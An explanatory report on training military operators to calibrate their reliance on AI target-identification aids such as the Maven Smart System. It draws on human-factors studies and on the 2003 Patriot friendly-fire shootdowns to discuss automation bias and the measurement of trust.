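# Training operators of AI decision-support systems for military target identification

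## What operators do with AI target detection and identification tools

Armed forces use AI decision-support systems to search images and sensor data for possible targets. This software, built at least partly on machine learning, offers a detection, label or recommendation that an operator may accept or reject. The operator may be an intelligence analyst checking labels on satellite images, a targeting officer turning checked detections into nominated targets, or an air defender watching radar tracks. Training has to prepare all of them to judge when to act on the software's output, when to look again and when to reject it.

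Automated help with identification is older than machine learning. In the 1980s the US military fielded two air-defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Both contained what *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) calls expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by engineers. The newer systems it lists include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System. There is enough public material on Maven to follow its operators' work step by step.

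### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Its first product, that December, was an algorithm that recognised objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm was about 80 percent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, took over the project's imagery work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

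The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, is the software platform that grew out of this project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the platform from the project's computer-vision models, which are one of its many data feeds. The platform shows the models' detections on a single map with drone video, radar, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used it to draw on 179 data sources in 2024. Users can also query the data in ordinary sentences through language models. Staff used to move detections between systems by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, counted eight or nine such systems in March 2026, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a count of "six,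 eight, ten".

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. At least half of the September users therefore had less than nine months' experience with it. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves, on any network they are allowed to use. The previous licence covered only certain commands and one secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Marines also file routine situation reports through Maven, so the number of people who check detections must be smaller than the total number of users, and there seems to be no public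 count of them.

A much-repeated claim for Maven is that it reduces the number of people needed for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, had matched the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022. It came from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that builds up from simulation to live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The published comparison also gives no rate of wrong identifications for either team. It is decent evidence that a small staff can move targets through the process quickly. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but the comparison does not show whether the smaller staff catches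 as many mistakes.

Army leaders want to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, with one person handling each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. The hourly figure is a goal, not a measured rate, but it gives an idea of the pace operators would have to train for.

### One image, from satellite to strike

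In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, described how it detected targets in mid-2023 using BAS-T (Broad Area Surveillance - Targeting), the Maven tool that searches large satellite images. A satellite might pass over a wood with a missile launcher at its edge and return an image taken with an optical camera or with radar, which works through cloud. A computer-vision model then searches the image for the classes of object it learned in training, such as launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Where it finds a match, a yellow box with a label appears on the operator's screen.

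Detectors commonly attach a confidence score to each label, which indicates how strongly the data fit that label. In a worked example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, every suggested target on the list has such a score. A score of 90 percent does not necessarily mean that 90 percent of labels with that score are correct, and a unit can find out how many are only by testing.

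An imagery analyst makes the first human check, accepting or rejecting each detection. False detections are much easier to catch than missed targets, because the software's box draws the analyst's eye to them. To find a launcher the software missed, the analyst has to search the unmarked parts of the image, and the tool saves time because nobody searches the whole image. Developers also use analysts' decisions to improve the model, so carelessly accepting a false detection can make later detections less accurate.

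The platform publishes the boxes to the whole staff in real time, without waiting for an analyst to review them. The field artillery intelligence officer, who links the intelligence staff to the guns, therefore sees them when the analysts do. Together they vet and validate each target, checking whether the intelligence is sound and whether the force should attack. They work from three documents that the commander has approved in advance. The high-payoff target list names the kinds of target that matter most, the target selection standards set how accurate and recent the information must be, and the attack guidance matrix sets out how and when to attack each kind. At this point someone can catch a correct label that is no longer useful, such as one on a launcher that has driven away since the satellite passed.

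Targets that pass screening go into Maven's Target Workbench, where the staff rank them and send them to the artillery's fire-control system or to an air operations centre. In an exercise in January 2023, the corps sent targets this way to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and to a B-52 crew, who bombed a range in North Carolina.

Approval rests with the commander. In the targeting cycle that the Joint Chiefs of Staff teach, the commander first sets objectives and guidance. Target development comes second, followed by an analysis of available weapons, the commander's decision, mission planning, execution and assessment. Maven supports the later steps too: a user can compare aircraft or batteries by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike from the same screen. In an example by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a military lawyer and the commander weigh an estimate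 of civilian harm against the risk that the target escapes. Both work from a summary. Unless one of them asks for the image, neither is well placed to notice that the "launcher" is a timber truck, so the analyst's check may be the only one anyone makes of the object itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also argue that such software structures the decision before any human enters it. They base this on how people work under time pressure, without measurements of staffs at work, but the order of the steps lends it some support.

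After the strike, analysts examine the damage and may discover that the target was misidentified. It is too late by then to protect the people there, but the model or the procedure can still be corrected.

### One radar track

Radar operators often have no picture to check. A track is a series of sensor readings that software has joined up as the path of one object. Evidence about what the object is, such as a photograph or an intercepted signal, arrives separately and often late. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes the operator's job as weighing that evidence, often by hand, until the identification reaches the confidence level that the rules of engagement require.

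When software tracks objects over time, a correct identification can become attached to the wrong object, an error that a still image cannot produce. Suppose a photograph shows that track A is an enemy vessel and track B a civilian one. The two pass close together and then separate. The software still shows two tracks, but nobody can now be sure which is which. An operator who does not know about the crossing will take the old photograph as proof that whichever vessel is now labelled A is the enemy, and Farrell warns that the result could be catastrophic. The operator can catch the error by asking when the evidence arrived and what the track has done since. If new evidence shows that one vessel is civilian, the other must be the enemy.

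Farrell also uses an old puzzle to warn about confidence figures. One doctor thinks a patient has a migraine (99 percent) or a stroke (1 percent). A second doctor thinks it is an allergy (99 percent) or a stroke (1 percent). Stroke is the only diagnosis they share, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Standard methods of combining evidence discard the remaining 0.9999 as contradiction and rescale the rest to total one, so stroke appears certain. The method Farrell prefers assigns the 0.9999 to "something neither doctor considered". Combining data from two sensors that disagree about a ship can produce the same false certainty. An operator who sees a very high figure therefore needs to know whether the software can report "none of the above".

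### How much a label establishes

People use "detect", "classify" and "identify" loosely, but the differences matter when deciding whether to fire. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) sets out the US Army's scale for observers and sensors. Detection means only that something may be of military interest and the observer takes a closer look, by zooming in or changing sensor. Several false alarms typically come first. Classification sorts the object into a broad class, such as tracked vehicle, wheeled vehicle or human. (In machine learning, "classification" means assigning any label, broad or specific.) Recognition narrows the class to a category, such as tank or personnel carrier, and identification picks out the model, such as an M1A2 or a T80. With people, identification means seeing enough to judge that someone is armed or a potential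 combatant, which can require telling a rifle from a rake.

None of these levels confirms whose side the object is on. The Army's definitions from about 1992 included allegiance in identification, but the 2005 revision removed it. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so an observer there may name the model correctly and still not know whether to shoot. Self and colleagues add that the scale does not cover the distinction between combatants and non-combatants, which depends on weighing several clues together with knowledge of the situation. Target identification for a decision to fire must establish both what the object is and whose it is. A Maven label such as "towed artillery" is only at the recognition level, so the staff must supply the rest of the identification.

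### Written rules and learned patterns

In a rule-based system, engineers write down the conditions for each identity. A rule might classify a track as a missile if it descends steeply above a certain speed. An instructor can teach that rule, and an operator who knows it can work out which harmless objects would also satisfy it. Developers instead train a learned detector on many labelled examples, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do with a vehicle under snow, so users learn its limits mostly from tests and experience. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed, for instance, that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and Probasco reports that they worked with the developers to improve it. The developers made and tested changes on a 90-day cycle. Engineers revise rule-based systems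 too, but retraining a learned detector may shift its mistakes in ways that no one can list for the operator in advance.

### Trust, reliance and error

Research on automation distinguishes trust in a tool from reliance on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An analyst trusts a detection model if he or she expects, before opening the image, that it will find any launcher in open desert. Reliance is behaviour, such as forwarding the model's detection without zooming in. Trust guides reliance, especially where a tool is too complex to understand fully, but an analyst with 72 seconds per decision may rely on a model that he or she distrusts.

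The tool can miss the launcher at the edge of the wood, putting no box on it, or raise a false alarm by labeling a passing timber truck as a launcher. A single accuracy figure, like the 80 percent for Maven's first algorithm, does not separate misses from false alarms. Either can lead to a human error. An analyst who sees no box and moves on without reporting the launcher makes an omission error, while one who accepts the box on the truck and sends it forward makes a commission error.

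Three further terms describe tendencies in how operators use these tools. Automation bias is relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst keeps accepting labels in fog although the unit's tests show that the model is often wrong in fog. Complacency is checking less than is needed to catch failures, as when an analyst who has seen two hundred correct boxes stops enlarging the image to check new ones. The two often occur together, and writers do not always distinguish them. Algorithm aversion is relying on an aid less than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst hides the boxes after one embarrassing false alarm and searches by eye, although this finds fewer launchers in the time available. A single commission error does not prove automation bias, because anyone who sensibly relies on a good but imperfect tool will sometimes accept its mistakes.

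### What training has to settle

To train a sergeant who spent ten years on Patriot and now checks Maven detections, instructors need to know how much of the trust and skill from the earlier system carries over, and whether it helps or does harm. They also need to know what the training should contain, and whether the sergeant must train on the specific tool, in the version and conditions of actual use, or whether a general course on AI would do. Hardly anyone has published direct tests of serving operators with fielded AI tools, so the evidence comes mostly from air-defence accidents, laboratory experiments with simpler aids and a few studies with military participants.

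## Calibrated reliance as the aim of training

Reliance on a tool is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's accuracy in the conditions at hand. An analyst who has learned this forwards a detector's reports of launchers in open desert after a quick look, zooms in on every box the detector draws in fog, and searches snowy woods by eye if the unit's tests show that the detector fails there. Lee and See point out that reliance on automation is rarely all or nothing. Instead of simply accepting or ignoring a box, the analyst can zoom in, look at a radar image of the same place, or ask for another satellite pass.

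Teaching operators to be confident in the tool is simpler than teaching calibrated reliance, but it works only as long as the tool is more accurate than they are, because the habit persists when it is not. Constant suspicion is also risky, even if it seems prudent when a mistake can kill someone, because an operator who rejects a good aid often replaces it with something worse. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, give the example of Army operators who refuse to use the Shadow drone's highly reliable automatic landing and instead land it by hand, following a long checklist that gives them more chances to make a mistake. According to *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a study of people supervising automated systems, operators who trust an aid too little also spend extra effort verifying its information and may neglect something critical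 as a result.

### Flags and silence

An operator has to respond both to the objects a detector flags and to those it does not flag. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting as though a target is there because the aid flagged one, from reliance, which in Meyer's narrower sense is acting as though nothing is there because the aid flagged nothing. How readily an operator should comply depends on the share of flags that are right, and how far the operator can relax when nothing is flagged depends on the share of unflagged objects that are harmless. These two shares can differ widely for the same detector.

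Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. It flags 90 percent of the real targets (its hit rate) and 5 percent of the other objects (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 18 real targets (0.90 × 20) and 49 other objects (0.05 × 980). Of its 67 flags, 18 are right, or about 27 percent. Only 2 of the 933 objects it doesn't flag are real targets, so it is right about 99.8 percent of those objects.

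A developer could truthfully describe this detector as 95 percent accurate, since it is right about 949 of the 1,000 objects. An operator told that figure, or told only that the false-alarm rate was 5 percent, might assume that 95 percent of the flags were right. Forwarding every flag would send 49 harmless objects on as targets. Dismissing every flag would be correct 73 percent of the time but would lose 18 of the 20 targets. The flags are useful because they narrow the search to 67 objects, but somebody has to check each one. At the 72 seconds per decision allowed by the Army's goal, one analyst could check the flags in 80 minutes. Checking the unflagged objects as well would take almost 19 more hours and find at most two more targets.

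The right response to the same detector depends on where it is used. On a front where 200 of the 1,000 objects are real targets, this detector flags 180 of the targets and 40 other objects, so 82 percent of its flags are right. It misses the other 20 targets, so one in 39 unflagged objects is a real target, compared with about one in 467 in the quiet sector. An operator who moves there from the quiet sector should comply with flags more readily and relax less about unflagged objects. Training that only taught the operator to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would get one of these responses wrong.

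Operators also have difficulty noticing when a detector becomes less accurate, because missed targets produce no flags. Suppose that snow cuts the hit rate in the quiet sector from 90 to 50 percent and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. The detector now produces 59 flags instead of 67, a difference few operators would notice, while the number of missed targets rises from 2 to 10. An analyst who checks every flag will still find none of those ten. To find them, the analyst has to know from tests that snow has this effect and search the unmarked parts of the image.

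People only partly adjust to the quality of warnings. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of an on-off warning. They took some account of how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. Maven draws its boxes on the image, so its analysts may have the same difficulty, although nobody seems to have tested this.

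Operators can also rely on an aid too little. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms give operators so much to check that they start to ignore alerts, including correct ones. False alarms can also make people trust an aid less when it gives no alert, although they are no evidence that the aid misses targets.

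### When the operator and the tool disagree

Operators often have their own opinion about an object and must decide whether to prefer it to the tool's. In a two-way choice, such as military or civilian vehicle, operator and tool disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Suppose the operator is right 77 percent of the time, the tool is right 84 percent of the time, and, for now, that their mistakes are independent. The tool alone is then right in 0.84 × 0.23 = 19.3 percent of cases, and the operator alone in 0.77 × 0.16 = 12.3 percent. They therefore disagree in 31.6 percent of cases, and the tool is right in about 61 percent of those. For an operator with accuracy p and a tool with accuracy q, the share of disagreements in which the tool is right is q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

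Now suppose that the tool's accuracy falls to 67 percent, perhaps because the enemy has begun to use a new kind of camouflage.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Tool right 84% of the time | Tool right 67% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 647 | 516 |
| Only the tool right | 193 | 154 |
| Only the operator right | 123 | 254 |
| Both wrong | 37 | 76 |
| Tool right when they disagree | 61% | 38% |

An operator who has nothing else to go on should side with the tool at 84 percent and against it at 67 percent. In both cases the screen shows the same kind of box and label, and quite possibly the same confidence scores.

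An operator who judges each case before looking at the label might notice that disagreements have become more frequent, about 41 in a hundred instead of 32. But a tired operator would see much the same thing. If the tool's accuracy stayed at 84 percent and the operator's fell to 60, they would disagree 43 times in a hundred, and the tool would be right in 78 percent of those cases. To find out whether the tool or the operator has become worse, someone has to check a sample of cases against better evidence.

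In practice, the operator's and the tool's errors are not independent, since fog, for example, blurs the image for both. This changes the percentages but not the rule, because whichever is more accurate overall is always right in most of the disagreements. Shared errors do make agreement less reassuring. In the table's first column, operator and tool agree in 684 cases and are wrong in 37 of them, or one in 18. If shared difficulties made both wrong in 100 cases, with the accuracy of each unchanged, about one agreement in eight would be wrong.

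An operator who always sides with the tool is right in 84 percent of cases, the same as the tool alone. But in 963 of the 1,000 cases, the tool or the operator's own judgment is right. An operator who knew which kinds of case the tool gets wrong could therefore do considerably better than either alone. This is the main reason to train for calibrated reliance instead of telling operators always to follow the tool because it is more accurate overall.

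These calculations require a right answer to score the tool against. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust far beyond problems that have such an answer. Benk and Sokol accept the idea for well-defined choices, but not for open-ended situations in which people are still working out their goals and options. In their example, a hiker in bad weather follows an AI tool's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there when the storm worsens, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker might have done better to wait or turn back.

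Identification is mostly a well-defined problem. The object is either a launcher or a timber truck, even if nobody finds out which until after the strike. The choice between attacking the launcher now, waiting until it has moved away from houses, and leaving it alone is less well defined. Calibrated reliance on the detector is a sound aim when analysts check its identifications, but a commander could give its output the right weight and still make a bad decision about whether or when to attack.

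### What people do with imperfect aids

A person with a good aid should do at least as well as the aid, since they can always copy it. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people did worse. They asked 160 US adults, recruited online, whether pairs of photographs showed the same stranger or two different ones. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 while seeing the answers of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 95 percent of the time. Their average accuracy was 82.2 percent alone and 91.3 percent with the aid. This was a large gain, but they would have scored 95 percent by copying the system, so they must have overruled more correct answers than incorrect ones. Before judging the aided pairs, they had predicted on average that they would get 81.5 percent right, which is also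 below the system's accuracy.

The participants who trusted the system gained more from it, with a median improvement of 10 percentage points against 6.25 for the 30 who said they did not trust it. The system was much more accurate than the typical participant, so accepting more of its answers was almost bound to help. With a tool that was right 67 percent of the time, the same attitude would have lowered most people's scores, so the result does not support teaching trust regardless of a tool's accuracy. Participants also judged their own ability poorly, as their confidence was not reliably related to how well they matched faces. Operators who do not know their own accuracy cannot apply the rule about disagreements, even if they know the tool's. Training therefore also has to give operators feedback on their unaided judgement.

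Smith and colleagues studied a task closer to weapons search than civilian face matching is, with 36 active-duty personnel who had trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants scrolled through sonar images in which dashed circles marked objects that the software had classified as the target, and they clicked to accept or reject each circle. The researchers set the software's error rates, which are secret, to match those of systems in service. Participants accepted about 25 percent of the incorrect cues and rejected about 20 percent of the correct ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart, though imperfectly. But this fairly sensible use of the cues did not help them find more targets. When rested, they found about 79 percent of the main targets both with and without the cues.

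Calibration also requires operators to respond to differences in accuracy, and there is little military evidence on whether they do. Wilson and colleagues had 22 Army drone operators spend an hour in a flight simulator with an aid that reported armoured personnel carriers. The operators had to confirm or deny each vehicle it reported. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half of them and 70 percent accurate for the rest. Afterwards, two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. A few individual questions did show that operators with the more accurate aid were more inclined to believe it over themselves when unsure.

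The gap in trust was widest among the most tired operators, who had been on duty for more than 12 hours before the simulation. This result is only suggestive, because dividing 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves about four in each group. The researchers had hoped to recruit 34 participants, but the pandemic prevented this. They also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions but did not report whether this differed between groups, so it is unclear from the study whether operators relied less on the worse aid.

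In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had twelve civilians each work with simulated software at two levels of accuracy. The software reported whether satellite data showed troop movements. Each participant came in on four days and used a supposedly different system each time. Two of the systems were right 84 percent of the time and two were right 67 percent, but nobody told the participants these figures. Participants could open the images behind a report and then agree or disagree with it, or leave it and spend their time choosing areas for the satellites to scan. Every 45 seconds they rated their trust in the system. Some people's ratings ranged from one end of the scale to the other, while others' stayed consistently high or low.

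Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, ran the same task with ten people. Trust tended to be higher for systems that were more accurate or explained themselves more naturally, but several participants gave similar ranges of ratings to different systems. Someone who is right 77 percent of the time should generally defer to a system that is right 84 percent of the time and favour their own judgment over one that is right 67 percent of the time, so ratings that hardly differ are a warning sign of poor reliance. They don't prove it, because both teams aimed to predict the ratings from brain activity and other signals, not to test whether participants relied less on the worse systems.

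### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In a common one, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as that the system is dependable or that it is deceptive. The Army, Navy and satellite experiments all used a version of it. It is quick and cheap, and a unit could easily take a rise in the scores as a sign that training had worked.

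Trust questionnaire scores can change without a change in how operators use the tool. Smith and colleagues kept participants awake for 24 hours and had them repeat the sonar task through the night. Participants' average trust in the cues fell from 3.40 when they were rested to 2.91 the next morning, but they accepted and rejected cues at about the same rates. An instructor who saw only the questionnaire would have concluded that tiredness was making operators rely less on the tool.

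Performance can also change while trust does not. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky and colleagues had participants supervise four simulated drones that searched for targets. The level of automation ranged from only detecting objects to marking each one as friendly, neutral or enemy unless the participant stepped in. *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates*, an editorial on the research, reports that performance seemed best at the two most automated levels, but trust did not differ significantly between any of the levels.

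Part of the difficulty in measuring trust is deciding when to ask about it. A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one score for the whole session, and Qin and colleagues note that memory and the outcome of the task can affect the answers. Asking every 30 or 45 seconds, as in the satellite task, captures changes in trust but interrupts the work. Rindfuss and colleagues hope to avoid the interruption by estimating trust from heart, skin, brain and eye measurements together with what people click on. Their model's estimates were fairly close to people's ratings in new trials when it had been trained on other trials by the same people, but were less accurate for people who were not in the training data. Even a perfect model would only predict how an operator would answer a question about trust. A single trust score also doesn't show whether an operator accepts too many flags or relaxes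 too much when the system raises none.

Behaviour is a more direct measure, but it can be hard to interpret. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded how many of the software's reports people opened, how long they looked and how often they agreed. An analyst who opens few images may trust the software, or may be busy or tired. Benk and Sokol observe that researchers often use agreement with an AI tool to measure both trust and reliance, which hides any difference between the two.

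The rate of agreement also doesn't show whether people agree with the right labels. Suppose that 60 of 100 labels are correct and two analysts each accept 60, so their rates of agreement are identical. One accepts exactly the correct labels. The other accepts 36 correct labels and 24 wrong ones, which is 60 percent of each kind, the same result that picking 60 labels at random would give on average.

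Smith and colleagues knew which cues were correct, so they could tell such people apart. They measured misuse as the share of incorrect cues that a participant accepted, and disuse as the share of correct cues that they rejected. An operator would need perfect knowledge of the targets to score zero on both, which is more than calibration requires, but the two figures show whether an operator errs toward accepting cues or rejecting them. A unit can calculate both figures from any set of images whose contents it has already confirmed.

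Both figures cover only the objects that the software marked. To measure how operators respond when it marks nothing, instructors have to include targets that it misses and count how many the trainees find. They also have to repeat the test in conditions where the software's accuracy differs, such as clear weather and fog. An operator who accepts labels without checking them at the same rate in both conditions is not calibrated, even if their average score is good.

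Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why an analyst makes mistakes. If he accepts bad labels because he trusts the tool, he needs to see it fail. If he distrusts the tool but accepts them because he has only 72 seconds for each, he needs more time or fewer images.

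## What Patriot and Aegis show about training for automated identification

Inquiries into the worst mistakes of Patriot and Aegis crews give unusually detailed accounts of what the software reported, what the crews did and how their services had trained them. Both systems identify objects using written rules instead of learned patterns, but their crews face much the same problem as a Maven analyst, because they have little time to decide whether to believe the software's identification.

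In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out threats, but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

### The British Tornado

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the track's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a transponder that should answer a coded signal with a coded reply, and got no answer.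 The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

Several failures had combined to put the crew in this position. Engineers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the criteria were broad enough that a landing jet could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture and could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

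The inquiry also found that training was one of the causes. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

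FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the operators were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor and belonged to a unit that had hit a real Iraqi missile the day before. It is unclear how long they could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says less than ten seconds. A minute is long enough for a crew to watch how a track develops or ask the neighbouring battery about it. If they have only ten seconds, they can do little except what they have drilled, and most of the remedy would have to come from better software and rules of engagement.

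The battery's mode is also uncertain. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. That fits the Ministry's description of a crew deciding to launch. If the battery was in that mode, a person approved the shot with hardly any independent evidence. The lack of an IFF reply must have looked like confirmation, but it was already one of the software's criteria for classifying the track as a missile.

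### The Navy F-18

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of its Patriot crews after the war. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a second check before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

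On 2 April electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, it hit a Navy F-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot.

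The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The commanders had already become warier of Patriot, but their precaution worked only if everyone who could give that order knew what it would do. No course before the war could have taught the precaution, because it was less than two weeks old.

Accounts differ on how far the soldiers were to blame. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, military investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true if the crews had learned habits that departed from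 the written procedures, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so less than two weeks after firing at friendly aircraft, Patriot was of little use against enemy missiles. Luckily, no more of those missiles came.

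### Two mistakes among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot engaged all nine, at least eight of them successfully. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice. That error rate, roughly 0.005 percent of sorties, is about a thousandth of the false-alarm rate of the detector in the earlier worked example. Yet 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, because there were so many more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

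The rate of false identifications may well have been higher, since this figure includes only those that led to a shot. But with some 60 Patriot units in the field, most crews must have finished the war without shooting at a friendly aircraft, and they would have learned from experience that they could trust Patriot.

### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions the Army made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and identification is much harder. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched automatic mode on. The Army considered the result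 a triumph, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

Users came to trust Patriot without question. They went on believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles, even though a series of Army tests had shown that it could misclassify tracks. Nobody put those results into operator training. The Army also used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley sees this as a common mistake about automation, which often requires more expertise because operators have to understand the software as well as the job.

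The training that remained consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews learned to fight an air battle as a fixed series of steps, much as they learned to set up the equipment, and they qualified by performing the steps correctly. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) points out that a trainee could pass every step and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports part of this. In it, the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

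Hawley and colleagues also compared how long people trained for similar jobs.

| Position | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The American enlisted operators spent more than half of their 19-week course on maintenance. The Israeli figure includes general officer training and time spent working in a unit, so the difference in actual air-battle instruction is smaller than it looks. Israeli operators also take regular practical exams and come off alert duty if they fail one. Hawley and colleagues had no error rates to compare with these training times. The table shows that other organisations thought such work needed far more preparation, but not how many mistakes the extra months prevent.

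Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that using Patriot in automatic mode would lead to trouble, so his diagnosis is more than hindsight, though the warning also gives him a stake in being right. He publishes no figures for crew experience before and after the cuts, and no differently trained crew faced the same tracks. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached parts of the same conclusion. The Board found that operators had learned to trust the software and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also blamed poor IFF performance and the lack of shared data between air-defence systems, which better training for Patriot crews could not have fixed.

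### What Hawley recommended and what the Army changed

Hawley's first requirement is that users accept that the system makes mistakes. They should build trust gradually, learning from experience which situations the system handles well and which need a closer look. Real errors are rare, so operators get little of this experience on ordinary duty, and instructors have to create it. His second requirement is hands-on training with hard cases until operators understand how the software reaches its decisions. His third is that engineers test a system with skilled users during development, while they can still change the design.

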